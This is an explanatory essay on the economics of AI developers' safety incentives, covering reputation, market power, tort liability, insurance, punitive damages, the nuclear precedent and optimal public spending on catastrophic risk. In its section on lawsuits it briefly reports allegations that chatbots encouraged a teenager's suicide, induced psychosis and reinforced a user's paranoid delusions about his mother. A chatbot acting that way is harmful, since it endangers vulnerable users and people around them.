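Customers often cannot tell how safe a product is before they buy it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. They assumed that customers share what they learn and never return to a firm that has cheated them. Losing customers does not deter a firm that only just covers its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. A price above cost deters cheating by giving the firm a profit that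 it loses if customers catch it.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the bond has to be. In the version where customers may fail to notice a cut in quality, the smallest sufficient margin is

(interest rate ÷ chance of detection) × saving from cutting quality,

with the interest rate and the chance of detection measured over the same period. Suppose a safe service costs $10 a month to provide, a careless one costs $6, and the interest rate is 1% a month.

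| Chance that customers detect carelessness in a given month | Margin needed | Price of the safe service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.04 | $10.04 |
| 10% | $0.40 | $10.40 |
| 1% | $4 | $14 |
| 0.1% | $40 | $50 |

A small margin is enough to make a firm avoid a fault that irritates customers every day. If the fault would stay hidden for decades, the firm would need to charge five times its costs, and customers might prefer a cheap, careless service. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something customers may be unable to judge even after buying. A minimum standard reduces the problem. One that raised the cost of the most careless legal service to $8 would halve the necessary margins.

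This seems to favour dominant firms, which tend to have higher margins, but Klein and Leffler's model does not require a monopoly. In the model, customers distrust any seller whose price is too low to make honesty worthwhile, so competing firms keep their prices above that level. They compete instead by spending on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as advertising or an expensive sign. An AI developer's brand would work this way, but its computer chips would be a weaker guarantee because it could sell them or rent them out.

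Market power might also help by limiting what a firm can gain from cheating on quality. A small firm in a competitive market can cut quality and sell as much as it can make at the going price, but Klein and Leffler note that a firm with market power would have to lower its price to sell more.

Rasmusen finds that a firm with a monopoly in one product can use its reputation there to vouch for a new product. A developer with a very profitable chatbot might therefore reassure hospitals about a new medical agent, because a scandal over the agent could endanger the chatbot's profits.

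The threat of losing customers gives a developer less reason to invest in safety when few of them would leave. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 business customers. The first faces strong competition, makes a profit of $1,000 a year from each customer, and would lose 60% of them if they learned that it had skipped important tests. The second is dominant and has captive customers, so it makes $3,000 from each and would lose only 10%. The scandal would cost the first developer $600,000 a year and the dominant one $300,000, even though the dominant one makes three times as much per customer.

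### Why airlines do not compete on safety

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, examines an industry whose customers care a great deal about safety but can hardly observe it. He starts with what crashes cost the airline. If *S* is the chance that a flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) the cost of achieving that level of safety and *D* the airline's own loss in a crash, then the expected cost of safety per flight is

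*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*) × *D*.

An airline that understands its costs will not cut safety below the level that minimizes the sum of its safety spending and crash losses, even if passengers would not notice, because further cuts would cost it more in crashes than they saved. A dominant AI developer may have a higher minimum level of safety than its rivals because it has more sales to lose.

Economic theory suggests that airlines should offer different levels of safety above the minimum. If one airline is safer and more expensive and another is riskier and cheaper, they avoid competing for the same passengers on price alone, and both can make a profit. This works only if passengers differ enough in how much they would pay for safety.

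In practice, mainstream airlines in the same region have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart. Savage thinks passengers probably differ in how much they value safety, but he gives several reasons why airlines do not cater to those differences. Crashes are too rare for passengers to use them to rank good airlines, and passengers cannot easily judge maintenance or training. An airline that advertised its low crash rate might frighten people away from flying. Legroom and departure times are easier to compare, so airlines compete on those. Regulation also rules out the riskiest options.

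Passengers can still recognize a few notoriously dangerous airlines, and the market seems to punish those. Passengers may also judge an airline by its home country. Savage cites figures for 2000 to 2007 that put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million for airlines from traditional rich countries and 1 in 800,000 for those from the least safe group of developing countries.

An airline therefore has good reason not to fall far behind its competitors on safety, but little reason to get ahead of them. The same may be true of AI developers. Customers may notice a model that is plainly worse than the others, yet be unable to tell which of three decent models is least likely to fail badly. If one developer served the whole market, customers would have no other model for comparison and might think poor safety was an unavoidable feature of AI.

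### How liability changes the comparison

Courts can penalize a firm even if its customers stay. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to meet a standard of care. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) compares these rules for firms that sell identical products to customers who underestimate the danger.

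Suppose customers would take 100 units of a free and harmless product, and one fewer for each dollar of price or expected harm. Each unit costs $20 to make with proper care and still causes $20 of expected harm, but customers think the harm is only $4. The best number to sell is 60.

| | Units sold by competing firms | Units sold by a monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 60 | 30 |
| Negligence | 76 | 38 |

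The product is equally safe under strict liability and negligence, whether a monopolist or competing firms sell it, because strict liability makes firms count the whole harm and the negligence standard requires the same care. For competing firms, strict liability also leads to the right number of sales. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling too few units. Under negligence, customers bear the remaining harm but underestimate it, so they buy more, which partly corrects the monopolist's restriction of sales.

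Polinsky and Rogerson find that with even more market power, no liability at all may be best. The product would be less safe, but the extra sales could be worth more than the lost safety. This conclusion depends on the harm falling on customers. If an AI model injures outsiders, extra sales mean extra injuries, and the case for reducing a monopolist's liability is much weaker.

Liability matters more when customers can't see how safe a product is. Daughety and Reinganum point out that a firm would spend nothing on precautions if it had no liability and customers couldn't see them. This leaves out repeat business. They also describe a model by Baumann and Friehe in which neither customers nor rivals can observe safety investment. In that model, the best policy makes each firm pay 1 + 1/(*n* + 1) times the harm, where *n* is the number of firms. A monopolist would pay $1.50 for each dollar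 of harm, and each of three competitors would pay $1.25.

Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, model liability and reputation together. The firms in the model sell products that differ from one another, and customers can also take care to avoid accidents. Full compensation could make customers careless, so the best rule may hold firms liable for only part of the harm and rely on reputation for the remaining incentive to make products safe.

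In this model, the effect of competition depends on its form. If products become more alike, prices fall and firms have less profit to protect, so courts should make them pay for more of the harm. If more firms enter, each has less to gain from its reputation but also saves less by cutting back on safety, so the best level of liability can rise or fall. Chen and Hua support the idea that high margins protect customers, but they do not show that fewer firms are always better.

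*Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2010) finds that liability also makes reputation more effective. In its model, customers punish a monopolist after an accident by refusing to buy for a while, which means they have to go without the product. When the firm also has to pay damages, a shorter boycott is enough to keep it careful. A shorter boycott is particularly useful to a business that could manage without its AI supplier for a week but not for a year.

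### Business and consumer users of AI

Businesses can observe some kinds of AI safety quite well. A travel agency can test a model on thousands of old customer enquiries before signing a contract. After launch, it will soon hear about common mistakes. An individual user sees far fewer conversations and may not recognize a wrong answer. Neither can easily measure the chance of a rare and serious failure. Outside tests and joint evaluations, like the one by OpenAI and Anthropic, could help.

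Consumers may find it easier than businesses to switch AI developers. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can open another in a minute, though they may lose their saved conversations. A business that has built its software around one model has to adapt and retest that software. If switching costs $200,000 and a safety fault costs the business $50,000 a year, switching saves money only if the business expects to benefit for more than four years. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. A business that designed its software to work with several models could switch much sooner, so the developer would have more reason to fix the fault.

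Frequent switching would not by itself show that the market rewards safety. If customers switch whenever a rival releases a more capable or cheaper model, developers have a strong reason to improve capability and cut prices. They have a reason to improve safety only if some customers would also switch to get a safer model.

The reward for a safer product also depends on how the developer charges. A developer that charges all consumers the same subscription price is like Spence's monopolist, and gains most from pleasing people who are close to cancelling. Large businesses can negotiate their own terms, so a hospital can offer to pay for stricter testing or ask the developer to accept liability for certain faults. A dominant developer could also make its promises more believable by making it easy for customers to leave, for example by letting them export their data and use the same software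 with a competitor's model.

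## How much of the harm a developer can be made to pay

A hospital can bargain with its AI supplier over who pays for a wrong answer. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using the same model has no contract with the developer and can get money from it only by suing. Tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injury, can therefore make the developer pay for harm to strangers, which a large market share cannot do.

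In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, argues that people who have to pay for the harm they cause should take enough precaution to balance risk and reward. For example, a developer that expected to pay $100 million if an accident happened would spend up to $1 million to make it one percentage point less likely.

### Why damages fall short of the harm

A victim first has to find out which model was involved. A scam email could come from any of a dozen models, including one running on the fraudster's own computer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers whom nobody catches from injurers who cannot pay. This matters because higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught, but not for an inability to pay.

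Dominance may help a little when harm is hard to trace to a particular developer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by the drug DES could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. California's Supreme Court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. If a court applied this rule to AI, a dominant developer would pay most of the damages. But the manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards, so a court might well refuse to apply the rule.

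The victim then usually has to prove that the developer did something wrong. American product liability once held manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous designs. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes a 1998 change in influential guidance for judges. Courts now tend to compare a design's risks with its usefulness, which is closer to a negligence standard. The victim of an AI accident might have to show that a different training method would have prevented it at a reasonable cost, using test results that only the developer has.

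The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better than the alternatives, partly because it takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. A developer receives only some of the value of a useful model, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage it from releasing models worth having. Under negligence, however, victims bear any harm that occurs despite the developer's reasonable care.

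Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that frontier AI developers should be strictly liable for harm, as people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite are in American courts. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

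Even when a victim proves fault, someone other than the developer may have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and whoever supplied the chatbot was not part of the case. When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm.

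Damages are often smaller than the harm. After a death, American courts mostly compensate relatives for lost income and companionship rather than for the years of life the dead person lost. A business that loses sales because a cyberattack has shut down its supplier usually cannot recover the loss from a third party whose carelessness contributed to the attack. Contracts can also cap what a developer owes its own customers, and a dominant developer can more easily insist on a low cap.

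These shortfalls multiply. Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm. Victims trace half of such accidents to a particular developer and prove fault in half of those. The court assigns the developer half the blame, and damages cover 80% of the harm. The developer then pays $40 million after one accident in four, or $10 million per accident on average. Any developer worth more than $40 million can pay in full, so becoming a hundred times larger would give it no more reason to be careful.

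### Firms that cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm is one that cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects its behaviour. If a firm worth $10 million might cause $100 million of harm, it can lose only $10 million, so under strict liability it takes as much care as if the harm were $10 million. It chooses the level of care, *x*, that minimizes

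*x* + (chance of an accident given *x*) × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller).

The table applies this to an invented accident that causes $100 million of harm. The chance of the accident is 25% if the firm takes no care and 25% ÷ (1 + *x*) if it spends *x* million dollars on care. As in Shavell's model, care does not reduce the assets available to pay victims. The best level of care is $4 million.

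| Firm's assets ($ million) | Care under strict liability ($ million) | Chance of an accident under strict liability | Care under negligence ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.6 |
| 36 | 2 | 8% | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 5% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5% | 4 |

Negligence gives the firm with $36 million more reason to take care, because spending $4 million frees it from liability altogether. Under strict liability, the same spending would only make a ruinous bill less likely. In this example, any firm worth more than $25 million would take full care under negligence. This requires courts to know what proper care is and to tell whether the firm took it, which is hard with AI.

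Shavell's result supports the case for large developers. If three firms worth $36 million each merged, the new company would have $108 million to lose and would take full care under either rule. Growth beyond $100 million makes no difference to how much care a company takes.

Growth may also increase the harm. If the merged company served everyone with one model, a single fault could affect three times as many people. If an accident did $300 million of harm, the company could pay only 36% of the damages, the same percentage as each of the smaller firms before the merger. A large company can also put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes make the parent pay.

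### Whether the leading AI developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout thought they were extremely unlikely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages). Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably would be. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they were losing money and much of their value lay in algorithms and in staff who could leave. They might still have been able to raise the $20 billion from investors, unless the accident scared investors away.

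Trout had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that it was not. The paper gives more weight to the race for market share, the spillovers from safety research and the industry's shared reputation. Trout's gut feeling was that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Shavell's model counts only a firm's current assets, but a company's leaders may care more about future profits or about winning the race.

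Anthropic's valuation has since risen from about $60 billion, the figure in Trout's paper, to $965 billion, the figure in Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026). A $20 billion liability would be about 2% of the newer valuation.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a passage in which Ball imagined a malicious user of an Anthropic model doing $5 trillion of damage in a cyberattack, when the company was worth $800 billion. Because a smaller catastrophe might be enough to destroy the company, Ball thought it had little incentive to prevent the larger one if doing so was expensive today.

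Baker thought "little incentive" was too vague and tried to quantify it. Much of a company's value disappears in a crisis, so Baker assumed that a firm worth $800 billion would be bankrupt after losing $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million, or 8% of the harm.

In Baker's model, the company would spend $13.3 million, more than a third of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. The shortfall is smaller than one would expect from the 8% because each extra dollar reduces the remaining risk by the same percentage. But the company's spending would still leave over $100 million of expected harm, compared with $8.7 million if it spent the full amount.

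Trout and Ball are each right about the accidents they had in mind. The largest developers could probably pay for a $20 billion accident, and growth has helped put Anthropic in that position, but none could pay for a $5 trillion one. If the company in Baker's example doubled in value, its expected loss would rise from 8% to 16% of the harm. That is an improvement, but the company's decision would still leave out most of the harm. Both calculations also assume that victims win in court, so they overstate what the developer would expect to pay.

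### Lawsuits and statutes

American claims about harm from AI mostly rely on state tort law, and the best-known ones involve chatbot users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed and treated the app as a product for some of them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, which accuse developers' chatbots of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide.

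In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's paranoid delusions about her. Adams was not the user in those conversations, so the case comes closer to the harm that market incentives miss. If her estate won, developers would have a clearer financial reason to protect people who never use their products.

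By contrast, one of the largest settlements did not involve physical safety. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book, for downloading pirated books. Copyright claimants avoid several of the problems that accident victims face. In this case they could identify the books and the company that had copied them, and the law sets damages per work, so nobody had to prove how much each author had lost.

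A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that build, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state attorney general collects the fines, so they do not compensate victims.

Illinois instead considered a bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill in May and endorsed another that required outside safety audits. Ball (2025) had proposed combining the two approaches in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could choose to have a government-authorized private body certify them, and in return would not be liable in tort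 when customers misused their models. The certifier's judgement would replace the threat of lawsuits over misuse, so the scheme would make people safer only if the certifier was stricter than the courts would have been.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. If the technical evidence is too hard for a victim to obtain or explain, a court can order disclosure and may presume that the product was defective or caused the injury. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

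The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but only when the victims are individuals. A company that loses money in an AI-assisted cyberattack has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Insurers' exclusions and compulsory cover

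Trout thought existing insurance would cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far. That was already changing as insurers wrote more exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, and that it is unclear whether older policies cover a third group.

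If insurers exclude harms caused by AI, business customers bear that risk themselves. This could strengthen a developer's incentive to work on safety if those customers insist that the developer accept the risk, though a dominant developer would find it easier to refuse. The exclusions remove little cover for catastrophes, because insurance policies already typically exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure and limit the payment for any one claim.

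Governments could require developers to buy insurance. Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses. LawAI, a research organization, gives the example of car insurers that monitor driving and invest in better headlight design. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the firm takes no care, because it pays the same premium whatever it does and the insurer pays for every accident. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. The utility might then cut inspections it would have paid for when its own $200 million was at risk.

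An insurer could check whether an AI developer had run a particular test. Judging whether the test would catch a dangerous ability nobody had thought of would be much harder, and the insurer would have no record of past catastrophes for calculating a premium.

Compulsory insurance may also reduce competition. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out firms with few assets even when their activity is worthwhile. A premium that Google would barely notice could stop a startup from training a large model. Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others' precautions, as American nuclear utilities do. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance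 business, though it did not fund Trout's paper.

Private cover of $20 billion would still pay for less than half a percent of Ball's $5 trillion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government cover the rest and charge developers a fee that rises with their risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk, and a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward them for honest answers. The developer would pay before any accident, so it would have a reason to reduce the risk even if a catastrophe would bankrupt it. But the scheme depends on an accurate estimate, and a powerful developer would have a lot to gain from lobbying to lower it. AI Frontiers suggests leaving the pricing to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

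### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil would instead charge developers for catastrophic risk after smaller accidents. Suppose a careless training method has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, but the developer could never pay $1 trillion in damages. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would expect to pay 1/100 × $1 billion, or $10 million. It would then have the right incentive, because that payment equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

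This works only if preventing the small accident also helps prevent the large one. Otherwise, the developer could train away the small failures and leave the catastrophic risk in place, which would also remove a warning. Weil accepted this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of further reducing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide how closely the two were connected and how likely the catastrophe had been.

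American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In the example they are 100 times the compensation. A $1 billion award might also bankrupt a small developer, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. A company of Anthropic's size could pay it, so the proposal would work best on the largest firms.

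Critics doubt that courts should make these decisions. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, apparently Ball, predicts that lawyers would stretch any definition of catastrophic harm to cover ordinary activities, and objects to leaving such technical questions to "random judges and juries". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects and wants government or neutral experts to investigate and reduce risks beforehand. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, but a developer that studies a danger may create evidence that it knew about the danger. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore discourage the safety research it was supposed to encourage.

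Weil argues that liability deals directly with the underlying problem, which is that developers do not bear the risks they create. Weil is responding to those who would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Liability also does not require a regulator to know in advance which precautions work. This is an advantage for accidents a developer can pay for, but much less of one for catastrophes, where a court would need much the same estimates as the regulator.

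### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power has a system for accidents too large for one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. Above that amount, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

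A proposal in Lawfare would make leading AI developers jointly liable for any catastrophic damage that the responsible firm could not pay. Suppose the leader is worth $60 billion, two rivals are worth $20 billion each, and one rival causes $100 billion of harm. That rival still loses only $20 billion, so joint liability does not directly make it more careful. But the leader now stands to lose $60 billion from its rival's mistake, which gives it a strong reason to demand better precautions. The leader would need a way to enforce them, such as expelling careless firms from the scheme, and antitrust law might limit what it could do.

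Price-Anderson also shows the danger of a liability cap. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion, about twelve times what the American scheme provides. Operators owe nothing for damage above the cap, which protects them much as bankruptcy would. Careful and careless operators also owe the same maximum contribution per reactor, so the shared layer does little to reward a company for its own safety.

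The American scheme can raise $16 billion without ruining anyone because it spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors. Five AI developers could raise the same sum by paying about $3 billion each, but Ball's cyberattack would cost them $1 trillion each. A developer that took over the industry would have no other developers to share the cost with.

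## Catastrophic harm to people outside the market

Courts and customers can make a developer pay for some of the harm its models do to strangers, but no penalty can cost the developer more than the company is worth. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If that is right, ordinary penalties leave out most of the harm a developer might do.

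### Why the developer's share falls as the harm grows

Once the harm exceeds a developer's value, the share that the developer bears is at most

the developer's value ÷ the total harm.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. An accident that killed 10,000 people would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer could pay for all of it. An accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and the developer would bear at most 10%. If it killed ten million, the developer would bear at most 1%. Private insurance would add little, because it covers only about $20 billion.

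The developer in the example would still gain from making a disaster less likely, since that protects its $1 trillion. But it would gain nothing from a shutdown procedure that cut deaths from ten million to two million, because, as Noema points out, a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose.

The developer might even prefer the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose one has a 1 in 500 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. The second design's expected harm is five times as large ($10 billion against $2 billion). But the developer can lose only $1 trillion either way, so its own expected loss is $2 billion with the first design and $1 billion with the second.

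Some victims could not penalize a developer even if it had plenty of money left. A farmer in Chad may never have bought anything from an American developer and would struggle to sue one in California. People not yet born cannot sue or take their business elsewhere. After human extinction, no plaintiffs or courts would remain.

Extinction would end the developer's profits even without a court ruling. But at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion would lose only 0.03% of that amount. In Shavell's model, a firm takes full care once it can pay for the worst accident, but no company could grow large enough to pay for extinction.

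### How far spending falls short

The incident-reporting example counted only the industry's own gains, which were 100 × √*g* when developers spent *g*. If people outside the industry gain nine times as much, the total gain is 1,000 × √*g*, and one more unit of spending adds 500/√*g*. This added gain equals the unit's cost of 1 when *g* is 250,000, so the best level of spending is a hundred times the earlier 2,500. The firm with a 60% share receives none of the extra gain, so it still spends only 900.

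The size of this gap depends on how long additional safety spending keeps reducing losses. Suppose instead that without any safety work, accidents would cost the industry 10,000 and outsiders 90,000, and that each 100 units of spending halves the remaining losses. The table compares the two assumptions. Each cell gives the amount spent, then the net gain to the industry and outsiders combined, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

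| Who decides how much to spend | Gains follow the square root | Every 100 units halve the remaining losses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with a 20% share | 100 (4%) | 379 (93%) |
| Firm with a 60% share | 900 (12%) | 538 (98%) |
| Monopolist | 2,500 (19%) | 612 (99%) |
| Everyone, including outsiders | 250,000 (100%) | 944 (100%) |

Under the halving assumption, a tenfold increase in the losses at stake justifies only 332 more units of spending, because just over three more halvings offset it. The firm with a 60% share spends more than half of the best amount, compared with less than half a percent under the square-root assumption.

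The halving column may still make the outcome look better than it is. The firm with a 60% share leaves losses of about 2,400, roughly 17 times the 144 that would remain with the best level of spending. If those losses come from a small chance of a catastrophe, the catastrophe is roughly 17 times as likely as it would be with that spending.

Both patterns probably exist in AI safety. A developer that knows about a particular flaw may soon run out of useful work on it, but research into how models acquire goals could keep producing useful results for a long time. The case for relying on a dominant firm is much weaker for the second kind of work.

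### What society should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate the best level of spending for society as a whole. He starts by comparing AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) by limiting economic activity. Many experts think that catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade are at least as large.

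At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. How much of that people should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries a cautious value of 0.01 and assumes a 1% risk of extinction. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 0.018, which implies spending about 1.8% of GDP.

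The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with an assumption much like the halving column in the table, except that some of the risk remains however much people spend. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People count only their own lives and place no value on future generations.

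On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
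| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and about two thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1%. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers produced median risk estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so that maximum is not extreme.

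In a third of the original runs, however, the best level was zero. The model justifies spending only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety, which roughly requires

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years × value of removing that risk > 1,

with the value measured in years of GDP. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing. The answer therefore depends heavily on how well money reduces the risk, and the ranges Jones used for this are assumptions rather than measurements.

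Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones said the right amount to spend on safety was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A developer has very little financial reason to make up the difference. Ten years of spending $310 billion a year would come to $3.1 trillion. Even if that removed a 1% extinction risk entirely, a developer worth $1 trillion would avoid only $10 billion in expected losses, and a monopolist worth $5 trillion would avoid $50 billion, less than 2% of the cost.

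Jones calls the externalities of the laboratories' actions "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the standard cost-benefit analysis governments already use implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, so the case for public spending does not depend on caring about the distant future.

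### Owners and employees would die too

A developer's owners and staff risk their own lives, and the company's accounts don't include that risk. Suppose 10,000 people own or work for a developer, and each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Together they would pay $1 billion. At the same rate, 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion, but the owners and staff count only the value of their own lives.

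The company may not fully count even its employees' lives in its decisions. Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2023), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, show that shareholders disregard some of the losses that a large firm's risks impose on workers and consumers, so the firm invests too little in preventing them. They suggest instructing firms to maximize the combined welfare of all three groups, but that would still leave out people who belong to none of them.

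The reply is stronger for the few people who run the company. A billionaire would presumably pay far more than $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, and a founder who controls a company can spend other shareholders' money to reduce that risk. A founder with 5% of the shares bears only $5 million of the cost of a $100 million safety programme but gets the full benefit of surviving. A founder who took the danger seriously might therefore spend much more than the company's profits would justify.

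However, fear for their own lives gives developers no reason to prevent disasters that harm only other people, such as an attack on a foreign country's power grid. Even when everyone is at risk, that fear may not make them cautious. Jones describes a laboratory that keeps racing because it thinks the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals. Jones also found in earlier work that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, so a founder hoping for a cure for cancer could accept the risk for selfish reasons.

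### Shareholders who own the whole market

Many investors own shares in almost every large company, so they lose money when one company harms another. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, showed that such shareholders want each company to maximize the value of their whole portfolio rather than the company's own value.

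Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company, including an AI developer. A safety programme would cost the developer $1 billion and save other companies $5 billion in expected losses. Considering only its own profits, the developer would reject it. The fund would lose $50 million through its shares in the developer but gain $250 million through its other shares, so it would favour the programme. Diversified ownership could therefore provide some of the incentive to invest in safety that a dominant market share is supposed to provide, without reducing competition.

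Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together own roughly 20% of the American stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*. Most of their funds track a share index. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, Azar, Duro and colleagues (2020) tested whether these managers had reduced pollution at about 8,000 firms. They found that the managers were more likely to meet with companies that had high carbon emissions, and that a company's emissions tended to fall after the managers' stake in it rose.

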